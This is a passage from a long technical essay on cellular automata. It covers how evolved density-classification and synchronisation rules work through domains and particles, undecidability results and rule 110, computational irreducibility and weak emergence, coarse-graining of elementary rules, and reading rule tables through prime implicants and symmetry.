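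All three rules have the same outputs for these two entries, so the difference must lie in the other 126, and the particles show what it is. Das and colleagues measured the border speeds in the generation 8 rule and found that a border with black on the left moves right at two cells per step, while a border with white on the left moves right at one. A white region inside a black one therefore shrinks by one cell per step, because its left edge catches up with its right edge. A black region inside a white one grows at the same rate. When the edge of a growing black region reaches a checkerboard, it crosses the checkerboard and comes out the other side as an ordinary black–white border. The checkerboard has almost no effect on which colour fills the ring.

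In the generation 13 rule, once a block-growing border appears, the ring ends up all 0s, whether or not an alpha has also split. These borders are rare in the generation 17 rule, so the outcome usually depends on a competition that needs the checkerboard.

Crutchfield and colleagues call the checkerboard an exaptation, a term the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced for a trait that has no use when it first appears and acquires one later. Someone who tested the two entries only in the generation 8 rule would correctly conclude that they did nothing for its performance, but would miss that they contribute to performance nine generations later.

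The experiment has some weaknesses. A flipped entry acts wherever its neighbourhood occurs, including in the disorder before condensation, so some of the loss in generation 17 may have nothing to do with competing blocks. The unchanged 0.500 in generation 8 is weak evidence, because a rule that scores no better than chance can hardly score lower on that test, but the unchanged 0.61 is more informative. The flip also removes a whole domain along with the four kinds of particle at its edges, so it can't show what any one kind contributes.

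### Errors that follow from particle speeds

Evolution also produced a finer comparison, between generations 17 and 18. Their rule tables differ in only three of 128 bits, but the score rose from 0.595 to 0.691. Crutchfield and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in the speed of beta, the border with black on the left, which moved right at a third of a cell per step in generation 17 and stood still in generation 18.

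The printed tables show how this happens. Under the generation 17 rule, beta goes through three shapes and ends up one cell further to the right:

```
step 0    1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0
step 1    1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0
step 2    1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 3    1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0
```

In the first step, only the fourth cell (neighbourhood 1111010) and the fifth cell (neighbourhood 1110100) change. The generation 18 table has the opposite output for both neighbourhoods, so under that table both cells keep their states and the pattern in the top row never changes. The third changed bit does not affect this border.

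A drifting beta biases the comparison of block lengths. Suppose a white block has a black block to its right, with a beta at each outer end. Gamma crosses the white block moving left at one cell per step, and mu crosses the black block moving right at the same speed. Both betas drift right at 1/3 of a cell per step, so gamma and its beta approach each other at 4/3 cells per step, while mu gains on its beta at only 2/3. Mu therefore reaches its beta first only if the white block is more than twice as long as the black one. Once beta stands still, both closing speeds are one cell per step and the bias disappears.

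In example b, the other particle rule in the first table of scores, the particles' unequal speeds produce a bias of the same size towards white. In the configuration that it misclassified, the particles needed about 85 steps to cross the 85 black cells and 128 to cross the 64 white ones, so the larger block was cut off first. (Crutchfield and colleagues print 103 instead of 128, but the order is the same.) The speeds also imply that all errors of this kind should turn a black majority white.

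This explains individual errors better than it explains overall scores. The generation 17 rule and example b both have a two-to-one bias in closing speed. Losing the bias raised the evolutionary line's score by nearly ten percentage points, but example b still has it and scores 0.766 on 149 cells, more than the generation 18 rule scores without it. Something else in example b must make up for much of the bias. It may be condensation, since black grew from 52 to 57 per cent of the ring in the misclassified configuration before the blocks began to compete, which would help against a bias towards white. Crutchfield and colleagues attribute example b's lower score to its unequal speeds. This is consistent with example b falling further behind the 32-digit rule on larger rings, but their table of model scores doesn't include example b, so the size of the effect is unclear. In his dissertation,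 Hordijk uses particle models to measure how much differences in particle behaviour between related rules affect their performance. He also proves the models correct and derives a formula for scaling them to larger rings.

### A second task

All the rules so far do density classification, and the particle account might have worked only because it suits that task. The group therefore tried another task, synchronisation, in which an automaton has to reach a state where all cells switch between 0 and 1 together, whatever the starting configuration.

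To make a uniform stretch of cells alternate, the table only has to map 0000000 to 1 and 1111111 to 0. But neighbouring stretches may alternate out of phase, one all 0s while the other is all 1s. A hand-written rule that maps 0000000 to 1 and everything else to 0 can't remove the borders between them. It succeeded on 54 per cent of random starts with 149 cells and on 2 per cent with 999.

In *Evolving Globally Synchronized Cellular Automata*, Das, Crutchfield and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm 100 times on this task. Twenty runs produced rules that synchronised rings of 149, 599 and 999 cells from all 10,000 random starts. The team filtered the space-time diagrams of one of these rules and found two main domains. One is the synchronised pattern, which alternates between all 0s and all 1s. The other is a zigzag, in which repeats of 1000 alternate with repeats of 1110.

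When two stretches are out of phase, the border between them lasts one step and then splits into two particles, which move apart at one cell per step as the zigzag grows between them. Suppose an out-of-phase stretch is 20 cells long and its surroundings are much longer. Both of its borders split, and the two particles that move inwards meet in the middle at step 10. They produce two fast particles, which move outwards at three cells per step. At step 20, each fast particle catches the slow one ahead of it, 20 cells beyond the original border. The particles vanish, leaving the short stretch in the phase of its surroundings. The density rule settles its competitions in much the same way, although a separate search produced it.

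Das and colleagues also explained why the earlier rules in this run failed. In the best rule of generation 1, every collision left at least one particle behind, so the ring almost never finished synchronising. In the generation 5 rule, two common kinds of particle destroyed each other, but one kind was about twice as frequent. The surplus particles all moved at the same speed and never met, and the rule succeeded on only 33 per cent of starts with 149 cells and 3 per cent with 999. By generation 13 the two most common kinds appeared in nearly equal numbers and approached each other faster, which raised the success rates to 57 and 27 per cent. Identical particles could still travel in parallel for ever. The zigzag, which appeared in generation 20, solved this by letting out-of-phase stretches compete by size.

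Hordijk and colleagues built particle models for five synchronisation rules in 1998. For the two middling rules, the models predicted scores of 0.332 and 0.492, and the automata scored 0.316 and 0.506. Synchronisation is harder to model because some collisions have more than one possible result. In the perfect rule, when the two slow particles meet, they produce a fast pair 84 per cent of the time and a single particle 16 per cent of the time. The result depends on the distance between them, but the model chooses it at random. Hordijk and colleagues later proved an upper limit on how many different results a collision can have. The limit depends on how much information about space and time the particles store.

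For the perfect rule, the model predicted a score of only 0.960. Part of the shortfall arises because the zigzag repeats every four cells and the ring has 149, which isn't divisible by four, so a real ring can never settle into the zigzag all the way round. The model tracks the particles but not whether a domain's pattern fits the ring, so some of its runs end in a state that the automaton cannot reach.

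## What it means that behaviour cannot be read from a rule

The Santa Fe group built the particle account from recordings of automata running. Someone who concludes from this that the behaviour of a cellular automaton cannot be read from its rule might mean any of these things:

- The rule does not fix the behaviour.
- The rule fixes the behaviour, but the only way to find out what happens is to run it step by step.
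- No general procedure answers questions about long-run behaviour correctly for every rule.
- No single entry in the table shows what the whole automaton will do.

The 128 bits of an evolved rule and the 149 bits of a starting configuration together determine the state of every cell at every later step, so the claim that the rule does not fix the behaviour is false. Working out the answer for one start takes at most 298 × 149 = 44,402 look-ups, which a computer finishes in well under a second. Each of the remaining claims is true of some automata or some questions, but people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

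### The pocket calculator

Crutchfield and colleagues ask how a given automaton performs its task, why one rule scores higher than another, and what kinds of mistake a rule makes. They write that such questions are "difficult, if not impossible" to answer from the bits of the rule table, or from raw recordings of every 0 and 1 the automaton produces. A recording contains all of the behaviour, so running the rule does not remove the difficulty. Neither the table nor the recording describes the behaviour in terms related to majorities.

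They compare reading the table to studying the equations of motion of the electrons in a pocket calculator to learn how it computes square roots. Reading the raw recording would be like taking a long series of snapshots of the electrons. Suppose the calculator starts with a guess, divides the number by it, and averages the guess and the quotient to get the next guess. For the root of 10, a first guess of 3 gives 3.1667 and then 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Someone who knows this method can explain why the answer takes so few rounds and why the last digit might be wrong. The equations of motion imply the same result, but they contain no guesses or averages.

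Different chips can use the same method for square roots, and similarly the hand-written density rule of 1978 has the same catalogue of particles as the best evolved rules, although its table is different. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers build a calculator in layers, from transistors to adders to a square-root routine, and so know in advance that a higher-level description exists. Nobody designed the evolved rules, so the Santa Fe group had to show by experiment that they had such a description.

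Crutchfield and colleagues also write that in most nonlinear systems the local equations do not "directly determine" long-term behaviour. The word "directly" is essential, because the rule does determine the behaviour. They explain that groups of table entries produce the domains and particles by acting together over many steps, and that no entry does so alone in one step.

No single entry shows how a rule behaves, because half of all possible rules share it. The entry that maps 1010101 to 1, which helps sustain the checkerboard, also occurs in the rule that turns every cell to 1 immediately. But changing a single entry can make a large difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* considers rule 110, a radius-1 rule that produces long-lived structures moving over a regular background, and flips each of its eight entries in turn. By the encyclopedia's classification,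 none of the eight resulting rules behaves like rule 110, so its behaviour depends on all eight entries.

The same is true of computer programs that everyone understands. One line of a sorting program does not show that the program sorts. This is a good reason not to study table entries one at a time, but someone might still be able to work out the domains and particles from the whole table, as Pita attempts to do for radius-1 rules.

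### What undecidability proves

A cellular automaton rule is nilpotent if every starting configuration eventually turns into the same uniform configuration and stays that way. The mathematician Jarkko Kari proved that the simple question of whether a rule is nilpotent is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every rule.

The proof for two-dimensional grids starts from a puzzle about square tiles with coloured edges. Given a finite set of tile designs, can copies of them cover the infinite plane so that touching edges always match? Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can answer this for every set. Any set of tiles defines a cellular automaton in which each cell holds a tile or is blank. A cell becomes blank if its tile doesn't match a neighbour's or if a neighbour is blank, and otherwise stays the same.

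If the tiles can cover the plane, a correct tiling never changes, so the rule is not nilpotent. If they can't, every cell has a mismatch or a blank within some fixed distance, and the blanks spread until they fill the grid. An algorithm that recognised nilpotent rules would therefore solve the tile puzzle, so no such algorithm can exist. For one-dimensional automata, Kari used tile sets in which two neighbouring tiles determine the next one, so that a tiling can serve as a space-time diagram.

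Two entries in the look-up table of the 32-digit density rule are enough to show that the rule is not nilpotent. The first entry maps 0000000 to 0 and the last maps 1111111 to 1, so a row of all 0s and a row of all 1s both stay as they are, whereas a nilpotent rule would take every row to the same final state. Kari's theorem rules out a method that decides nilpotency for all rules, but a particular rule may still be easy to decide.

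Kari later proved a much broader theorem, modelled on Henry Rice's theorem about computer programs. The limit set of a rule contains the configurations that can still occur after any number of steps. Kari showed that every property that some limit sets have and others lack is undecidable. His theorem allows any number of cell states. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) extends it to one-dimensional automata with two states, with only one exception. An algorithm can tell whether the limit set contains every configuration, which is the same as whether every configuration has a predecessor.

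The 32-digit rule fails this test. If every configuration had a predecessor, exactly half of the table's 128 outputs would be 1s, but only 63 are. Some patterns can therefore appear in a starting configuration but never afterwards.

Delacourt (2021), in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proves that all non-trivial properties of generic limit sets are undecidable. Mathematicians defined these sets to leave out atypical behaviour, so the result rules out one version of the objection that the undecidability comes from starting configurations that would hardly ever occur.

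The infinite row matters more, because a ring of 149 cells has only about 7 × 10⁴⁴ configurations. Every run on the ring eventually repeats itself, so any question about its long-run behaviour is decidable by a complete search, though nobody could finish one. Sutner, in *Linear Cellular Automata and Decidability*, draws a similar boundary for one-dimensional automata on infinite rows. The general decision methods cover a bounded number of steps, while undecidability is closely tied to questions about the entire future, such as whether one configuration will ever turn into another. The density task is limited to 298 steps, so it falls within the bounded case.

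### Rule 110 and the cost of prediction

Undecidable questions can also arise about a single rule, if that rule is universal. A universal rule can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting configuration. Rule 110 is the best-known example. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes how to translate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row for rule 110. The row encodes the machine and its data in a central pattern and two others, one repeating endlessly to the left and one to the right.

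Cook's proof that rule 110 is universal uses a simpler device called a cyclic tag system, which has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words. At each step it deletes the first digit of the string. If that digit was a 1, it adds the current word to the end of the string. It then moves to the next word in the list, returning to the first word after the last. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that the proof shows that some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, and that rule 110 can simulate a class of cyclic tag systems that includes this one. In rule 110, moving structures stand for the digits and words, and their collisions carry out the deletions and additions.

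It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every starting row, whether rule 110 will ever produce a given pattern, even though the rule has only eight entries and all of them are known. Some starting rows are still easy to predict, such as a row of all 0s, which never changes. The proof that rule 110 is universal depends on a high-level description of the rule in terms of moving structures and collisions, so a rule can be universal and still have a useful description of this kind.

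We can always predict a limited number of steps by running the rule, so the question is how much faster another method could be. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports that predicting *t* steps of rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input size. NC is the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve far faster, in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. If predicting rule 110 were in NC, every problem in P would be too, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports that prediction is also P-complete for certain small machines that simulate rule 110, even with bounded starting conditions.

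This result does not prove that a predictor has to go through every step, since it is consistent with a method that needs only a hundredth of the steps, or even the square root of their number. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many problems in machine learning need long chains of computation, and use rule 110 as an example. They write that computing a later cell requires simulating each step in sequence, which is more than P-completeness shows. They also note that such results describe the hardest cases, so a faster method might work for most cases that arise in practice, and that an approximate answer might be good enough.

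Both limits matter for density classification, where the 32-digit rule itself fails on more than a fifth of random starts with 149 cells. The particle account also provides a shortcut. In the earlier example of a ring with 70 white cells and 79 black ones, running the rule until the ring turns black takes more than 20,000 look-ups, while someone who knows the particles only has to compare 70 with 79. The shortcut starts at condensation, and the Santa Fe group still ran the rule for the disorderly steps before that.

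### Irreducibility and weak emergence

Stephen Wolfram, who made the first systematic study of the 256 elementary rules, called a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome with drastically less work than running it. He sorted rules into four classes by how their space-time diagrams look. Class 1 rules become uniform, class 2 rules form stable, periodic or nested patterns, class 3 rules look random, and class 4 rules produce localised structures that move and interact. He conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

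In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld call this definition "somewhat loose", because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Wolfram also allows irreducible systems to have some "superficial" reducibility, without clearly distinguishing it from the real kind. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore use a weaker meaning, in which a system is irreducible if its long-run behaviour is undecidable. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule they know to be irreducible in this sense.

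A pattern can be surprising and still be predictable without a simulation, so a complicated appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces rule 90 with a row of students, each of whom wears a hat to class if exactly one of the two students beside them wore one to the previous class. If only one student starts with a hat, an intricate pattern develops. The encyclopedia quotes the social scientist Joshua Epstein on such "macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge", and it puts rule 90 in class 3. But rule 90 has an exact shortcut. When the number of steps is a power of two, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells that many places to its left and right was 1 at the start. So after 1,024 classes, in a long enough row, exactly two students are wearing hats, each 1,024 seats from the student who wore the first one.

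The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from the local rule and the starting conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. The emergence is weak because the parts and their interactions still determine everything, and the large-scale property adds no new causes. The definition seems to fit cellular automata well, since they are deterministic but still surprise the people who study them.

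One difficulty is that many striking large-scale properties have shorter derivations. Mitchell's *Computation in Cellular Automata* (1998) describes an example from the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which each cell has eight neighbours. A 1 stays a 1 if two or three of its neighbours are 1s, and a 0 becomes a 1 if exactly three are. John Conway, who invented the game, asked whether a pattern could grow without limit. In 1970 William Gosper found one that does, a stationary "glider gun" that sends out a small moving pattern called a glider every 30 steps.

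We can prove that the growth never stops by following the gun for one cycle and checking that it returns to its original state and that the new glider moves away without disturbing it. A simulation alone could never prove this, because it would have to run forever. By Bedau's definition, then, unlimited growth would not be weakly emergent. The outcome of a contest between two blocks under the density rule would not be weakly emergent either.

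Whether a derivation exists does not depend on how someone discovered it, so a defender of the definition cannot rely on the fact that people found the glider gun and the particles by experimenting. If a property counts as weakly emergent only until someone finds a shortcut, the definition depends on what people currently know. If a property counts only when no shortcut exists, showing that any property qualifies is very hard, for the same reasons that proving a rule irreducible is hard.

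The line between simulation and derivation is also unclear. Each step of a simulation is a deduction from the rule, and the argument about the glider gun includes 30 such steps. The difference seems to be one of degree, between derivations that become as long as the process itself and those that stay shorter.

The definition also does not distinguish organised behaviour from disorder. If there is no shortcut for predicting a rule whose behaviour looks random, the exact number of 1s on a large ring after 500 steps is weakly emergent, although nobody would call it a pattern. The particles are the clearest example of organisation in the evolved rules, yet they make the outcome easier to predict.

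*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) objects to irreducibility, arguing that it depends on the level of description. The air molecules in a room move in extremely complicated ways, but the pressure, volume and temperature of the air obey a simple law. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers from irreducibility that nothing about a system is predictable. The gas law still doesn't predict where any molecule will be, so a process can be irreducible in its details even when its overall behaviour is predictable.

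### Simple laws for complicated rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether complicated automata have simpler large-scale laws by trying to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules. To coarse-grain a rule is to replace blocks of cells with single larger cells, discard some of the detail, and find a new rule that the larger cells obey. For blocks of *N* cells, the method works like this:

1. For every possible combination of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for *N* steps and record the new pattern of the middle block.
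2. Assign each of the 2ᴺ possible block patterns to a coarse state, such as 0 or 1.
3. Check whether the coarse states of the three blocks always determine the coarse state of the middle block *N* steps later.
4. If they do, the results form the table of a coarse rule. If they don't, try another assignment or another block size.

If *f*ᴺ stands for *N* steps of the original rule, *P* for the assignment and *g* for the coarse rule, the condition is

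*P*(*f*ᴺ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *g*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃))

for all blocks *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Israeli and Goldenfeld required it to hold exactly. When it does, running the original rule and then discarding the detail gives the same result as discarding the detail first and running the coarse rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces space-time diagrams that look random, but it has a very simple coarse rule when its cells are grouped in blocks of three. A block counts as 1 if all three of its cells are 1s, and as 0 otherwise. The coarse rule is rule 128, under which a block is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1s.

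The reason is in rule 146's table, which produces a 1 only from 001, 100 and 111. Suppose three neighbouring cells all become 1s. Each cell's neighbourhood overlaps the next by two cells, so if the first is 001, the second must begin with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 produces a 1. If the first is 100, the second has to be 001, and then the third can't produce a 1. So all three must be 111, which means three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s. By the same argument, those five come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore all 1s after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were all 1s before. In those three steps, a run of 1s that fills seven blocks shrinks from 21 cells to 15, which fill five blocks.

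This law holds whatever the rest of the row looks like. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that a small change to a block that isn't all 1s can alter the fine pattern over a region that keeps growing, without changing the coarse pattern. The coarse rule gives no information about the random-looking texture that makes rule 146 seem complicated.

Some coarse rules are more informative. Rule 184 is the road-traffic rule from Fukś's two-rule solution, in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two, gave each block one of three coarse states (no cars, one car or two cars), and found an exact coarse rule. The regions it produces correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams, apart from a small effect at the edges of the jams.

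They found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complex a physical system is, because people usually want to predict only its coarse features.

The figure of 240 includes some laws with very little content. For example, rule 110 coarse-grains to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. This works because rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010. If a block of five cells counts as 1 when it contains that pattern and as 0 otherwise, every block is 0 from the first coarse step onwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this trivial. It is also the only case they found of an elementary rule that has been proved undecidable but has a decidable coarse version.

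The 32-digit density rule has a law of this kind too. Its digits include unequal numbers of 0s and 1s, which guarantees that some pattern never appears after the start, so someone could build a coarse rule from that pattern in the same way. That coarse rule would be exact, but it would not explain how the automaton compares two blocks. The particle account, though approximate, explains most of the density rule's successes and errors.

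Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example outside the elementary rules, in Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's 14-state universal automaton. The design leaves part of the rule table unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with entries that leave a cell unchanged, they found a four-state coarse rule under which no cell ever changes. The coarse rule represents only three kinds of persistent structure.

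*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the first report on these experiments, uses an artificial case to show that the predictable part of a system may have little to do with the rest. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and neither affects the other. Ignoring the letters leaves a simple, predictable automaton, but that automaton can't be used to predict the letters.

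Exactness alone is therefore not enough to choose among coarse descriptions. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney relate coarse-grainings to the structures that people identify as emergent. To do this, they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The 16 exceptions may only reflect limited computing power. Israeli and Goldenfeld think so, and argue that almost every rule can be coarse-grained with large enough blocks. In their tests on thousands of random rules, the share with at least one impossible block pattern approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew. This is mainly evidence that rules can be coarse-grained to trivial laws, like the one found for rule 110. In another experiment, they excluded laws based on a single impossible pattern by requiring equal numbers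 of states to map to 0 and to 1. The tables with the shortest descriptions were still the easiest to coarse-grain. A table for large blocks has a short description because a small rule generates it, but they call the general connection between short descriptions and coarse-graining a conjecture.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, made the search much faster by assigning block patterns one at a time and abandoning an assignment as soon as it led to a contradiction. They checked every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 exceptions, which left open whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all. Rule 154 and its variants are among the exceptions but belong to class 2, so the exceptions are not all complicated.

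Pita reported in March 2026 that nobody had identified a regular domain in Rule 30's space-time diagrams, and particles cannot be defined without domains. He also noted that no general method yet existed for reading the mechanisms behind such structures from a rule table. Rule 30's table has eight entries and the evolved density rule's has 128, but only the density rule has a known catalogue of domains and particles.

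## How much can be read forward from the rule table

Some large-scale laws can be proved from a rule table by a short argument, without running the automaton. Rule 14, one of the 256 elementary rules, produces a 1 from 001, 010 and 011 and a 0 from everything else. *Approximating dynamics of a number-conserving cellular automaton by a finite-dimensional dynamical system* (2026) uses the fact that this rule never changes the number of 01 pairs, the places where a 1 directly follows a 0. The eight table entries are enough to prove this. If the cell before a pair is 0, the pair moves one cell left in the next step, and if that cell is 1, the pair stays where it is. No other pairs appear, so the count is the same at every step, on a ring of any size.

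Mathematicians can work out much more from the rule tables of group cellular automata, such as Rule 90. In these automata, states combine by a kind of addition, and updating the sum of two configurations gives the sum of their updates. *A Divide and Conquer Algorithm for Deciding Group Cellular Automata Dynamics* (2025) reports that if the order of addition doesn't matter, easy checks on the local rule determine whether every configuration has a predecessor and whether the rule is chaotic. Kari's theorems don't rule out such checks for a restricted class, because they are about cellular automata in general.

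How much people can read from a rule also depends on how it is written. *Conditional traffic-like rules for particle-flow simulation in cellular automata* (2025) considers a two-dimensional automaton that conserves the number of particles. With only the bare table, people can do little except simulate the automaton. When the same rule is rewritten as a few conditional traffic rules, they can follow each particle separately.

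The 32-digit density rule has neither of these helpful properties. It changes the number of 1s, and it isn't a group automaton, because its table contains 63 1s and the table of a two-state group automaton of radius 3 would contain either 64 or none. Reading the rule therefore requires a method that works on any table.

### Prime implicants

A three-input OR outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Its table has eight rows, but most of their content is redundant. If the first input is 1, the other two make no difference, so we can write 1## → 1, where the wildcard # stands for either value. Similarly, #1# → 1 and ##1 → 1. The only remaining row is 000 → 0.

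Each of these four lines is a prime implicant, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be dropped. The line 11# → 1 is also true, but it isn't a prime implicant because it still holds without the second 1. Engineers simplifying circuits have long used the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to find all the prime implicants of a table.

Pita lists five for rule 18:

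```
0#0 → 0     1#1 → 0     #1# → 0     001 → 1     100 → 1
```

Under rule 18, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. The line 0#0 → 0 explains the rule's domain, in which every second cell is 0 and the others are free. Each free cell has a 0 on both sides, so it becomes 0 whatever it was before. After one step, every second cell is again 0, with the pattern shifted by one place. This proves that the pattern sustains itself, using only one of the table's five lines.

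The five lines make it easy to check a proposed domain, but they don't show which pattern to try. Researchers already knew this one from recordings.

### Two relatives that look unrelated

Marques-Pita and Rocha (2011), in *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*, applied the same compression to density rules of radius 3. They call it schema redescription, and they add a symbol for inputs that can trade places without affecting the output. Their main example is the rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin wrote by hand in 1978. Under that rule, a 0 takes the majority state among itself, its left neighbour and the third cell to its left, while a 1 does the same on its right. Marques-Pita and Rocha use its mirror image, which works equally well. The 128 entries reduce to two conditions for changing state:

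- A 0 becomes 1 if the first and third cells to its right are both 1.
- A 1 becomes 0 if the first and third cells to its left are both 0.

Each condition is the other with the colours and directions swapped, and in all other cases the cell stays as it is.

Much of the particle catalogue follows from these two conditions with pencil and paper. Uniform regions stay as they are. In a checkerboard, the first and third cells on either side always have the opposite state, so every cell flips and the checkerboard persists. Where black is on the left and white on the right, neither border cell meets its condition for changing, so the border stands still. Where white is on the left, both border cells flip and a checkerboard starts to grow. Where a black region has a checkerboard on its right, black gains three cells per step:

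```
step 0   1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
step 1   1 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1
step 2   1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0
```

These are the particles beta, alpha and eta, and their speeds match those the Santa Fe group measured from recordings. The group's remark about the bits of a rule table is fair for a table written as 32 hexadecimal digits, but too pessimistic for one that compresses this well.

The other rule in the comparison comes from genetic programming, a form of artificial evolution that works on formulas or small programs instead of strings of bits. David Andre, Forrest Bennett and John Koza found it in 1996. Their abstract, reproduced in the Genetic Programming Bibliography, calls it "qualitatively different from other rules" and mentions its large number of domains and particles. Marques-Pita and Rocha identified at least ten domains, which allow 90 kinds of boundary, while the hand-written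 rule has three domains and six boundaries. Anyone comparing the two catalogues would take the rules for strangers. But the evolved rule also reduces to two conditions:

- A 0 becomes 1 if the third cell to its right is 1 and at least one of three others is 1: its right neighbour, its left neighbour or the third cell to its left.
- A 1 becomes 0 if the third cell to its left is 0 and at least one of three others is 0: its left neighbour, its right neighbour or the third cell to its right.

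Whenever the hand-written rule changes a cell, the evolved rule changes it too. The evolved rule keeps the requirement on the third cell but accepts two alternatives to the requirement on the nearest cell. On 149 cells it scores about 0.822, compared with 0.815 for the hand-written rule.

Marques-Pita and Rocha infer that many of the extra domains play no part in the computation. Under the evolved rule, a cell becomes or stays 0 if the cells three places away on both sides are 0, whatever the five cells in between contain. Several patterns can therefore occupy the same stretch of the ring without affecting one another, and different mixtures of them look like different domains. Marques-Pita and Rocha show one collision in which the particles that come out appear to be the same as those that went in. They conclude that research on complex systems pays too much attention to emergent patterns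 and too little to local rules, and that a full account needs both.

The relation between the two tables is exact, but the claim about redundant domains is less secure. It rests on an inspection of space-time diagrams, the structure of the conditions and the closeness of the scores. One test would be to merge the supposedly equivalent domains in a particle model and check whether the model still predicts the rule's score. Rules with similar tables can behave very differently, as the generation 17 and generation 18 density rules do, so comparing the tables alone doesn't show which differences matter.

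Compression is also less helpful for the best rules. Marques-Pita and Rocha, in *Conceptual Structure in Cellular Automata*, list the conditions for a rule that scores about 0.86. That rule needs twelve prime implicants for changes from 0 to 1 and nine for 1 to 0, while the hand-written rule needs one for each.

### What symmetry in a table guarantees

The same work found that a process-symmetric rule, whose table is unchanged by swapping 0 with 1 and left with right, must classify black and white majorities equally well over all random starts. This is because every start has an equally likely partner with the colours and directions reversed. The hand-written rule is process-symmetric, and in tests with 100,000 starts for each majority, it classified 81 per cent correctly in both cases. An evolved rule from Das and colleagues, which isn't process-symmetric, classified 84 per cent correctly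 with a white majority and 70 per cent with a black one.

A process-symmetric rule of radius 3 has exactly 64 ones in its table, because its neighbourhoods form 64 pairs with opposite outputs. The 32-digit rule has 63, so counting them shows that the rule isn't symmetric and may favour one colour. This isn't apparent from its particle catalogue. The count doesn't show which colour the rule might favour, or by how much.

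Symmetry also makes the search for good rules easier. Marques-Pita and Rocha searched only symmetric rules built from conditions that mention two neighbours each. About three billion of these have between two and eight conditions for each direction of change, a tiny fraction of all radius-3 tables. Eight runs produced a rule that scored about 0.843, well above the best rules that the Santa Fe group evolved by flipping and recombining bits. They reached about 0.85 by making an existing evolved rule symmetric. Mitchell, who had helped to evolve the original particle rules, joined them on a companion paper, *The Role of Conceptual Structure in Learning Cellular Automata* (Marques-Pita, Mitchell and Rocha, 2008), which reported the most balanced scores yet seen on the task.

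### A density classifier designed for something else

The hand-written rule is probably as readable as a density rule can be, but its inventors were not looking for a density classifier. The abstract of the original paper, *One-Dimensional Uniform Arrays That Wash Out Finite Islands* (Gach, Kurdyumov and Levin, 1978; Gach is another spelling of Gács), is about uniform states that recover from damage and does not mention majorities. It calls a state attracting if the state persists and any finite deviation from it disappears in a finite time. The paper gives three simple systems with more than one attracting state, then adds random noise to test whether they can retain information about their starting state.

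Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, write that the Gacs-Kurdyumov-Levin rule came out of research on reliable computation and phase transitions and was not meant for any particular task. Mendonça and Simões (2017), in *Density classification performance and ergodicity of the Gacs-Kurdyumov-Levin cellular automaton model IV*, credit its three inventors with introducing density classification, but as a by-product. So the inventors may well have noticed the connection with majorities, but they did not start from it.

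Erasing islands is a different ability from finding majorities. *Restricted density classification in one dimension* (Taati, 2015) cites a proof that under the hand-written rule, an island of at most *n* cells in an otherwise uniform infinite row disappears within 2*n* steps. The particle speeds give the same figure. When a black island of *n* cells is surrounded by white, mu takes *n* steps to cross it, and the delta it sets off catches gamma *n* steps later.

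Taati then proves that any automaton that erases islands this efficiently will, with probability 1, correctly classify a random infinite row whose density of 1s is close enough to 0 or 1. For this rule, the proof covers densities below 1/576 or above 575/576. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011) conjectures that the rule succeeds at every density except one half, but Taati describes the densities between those two ranges as an open problem. He also notes that every rule of this kind misclassifies some specially arranged rows at almost any density, including rows made almost entirely of 1s.

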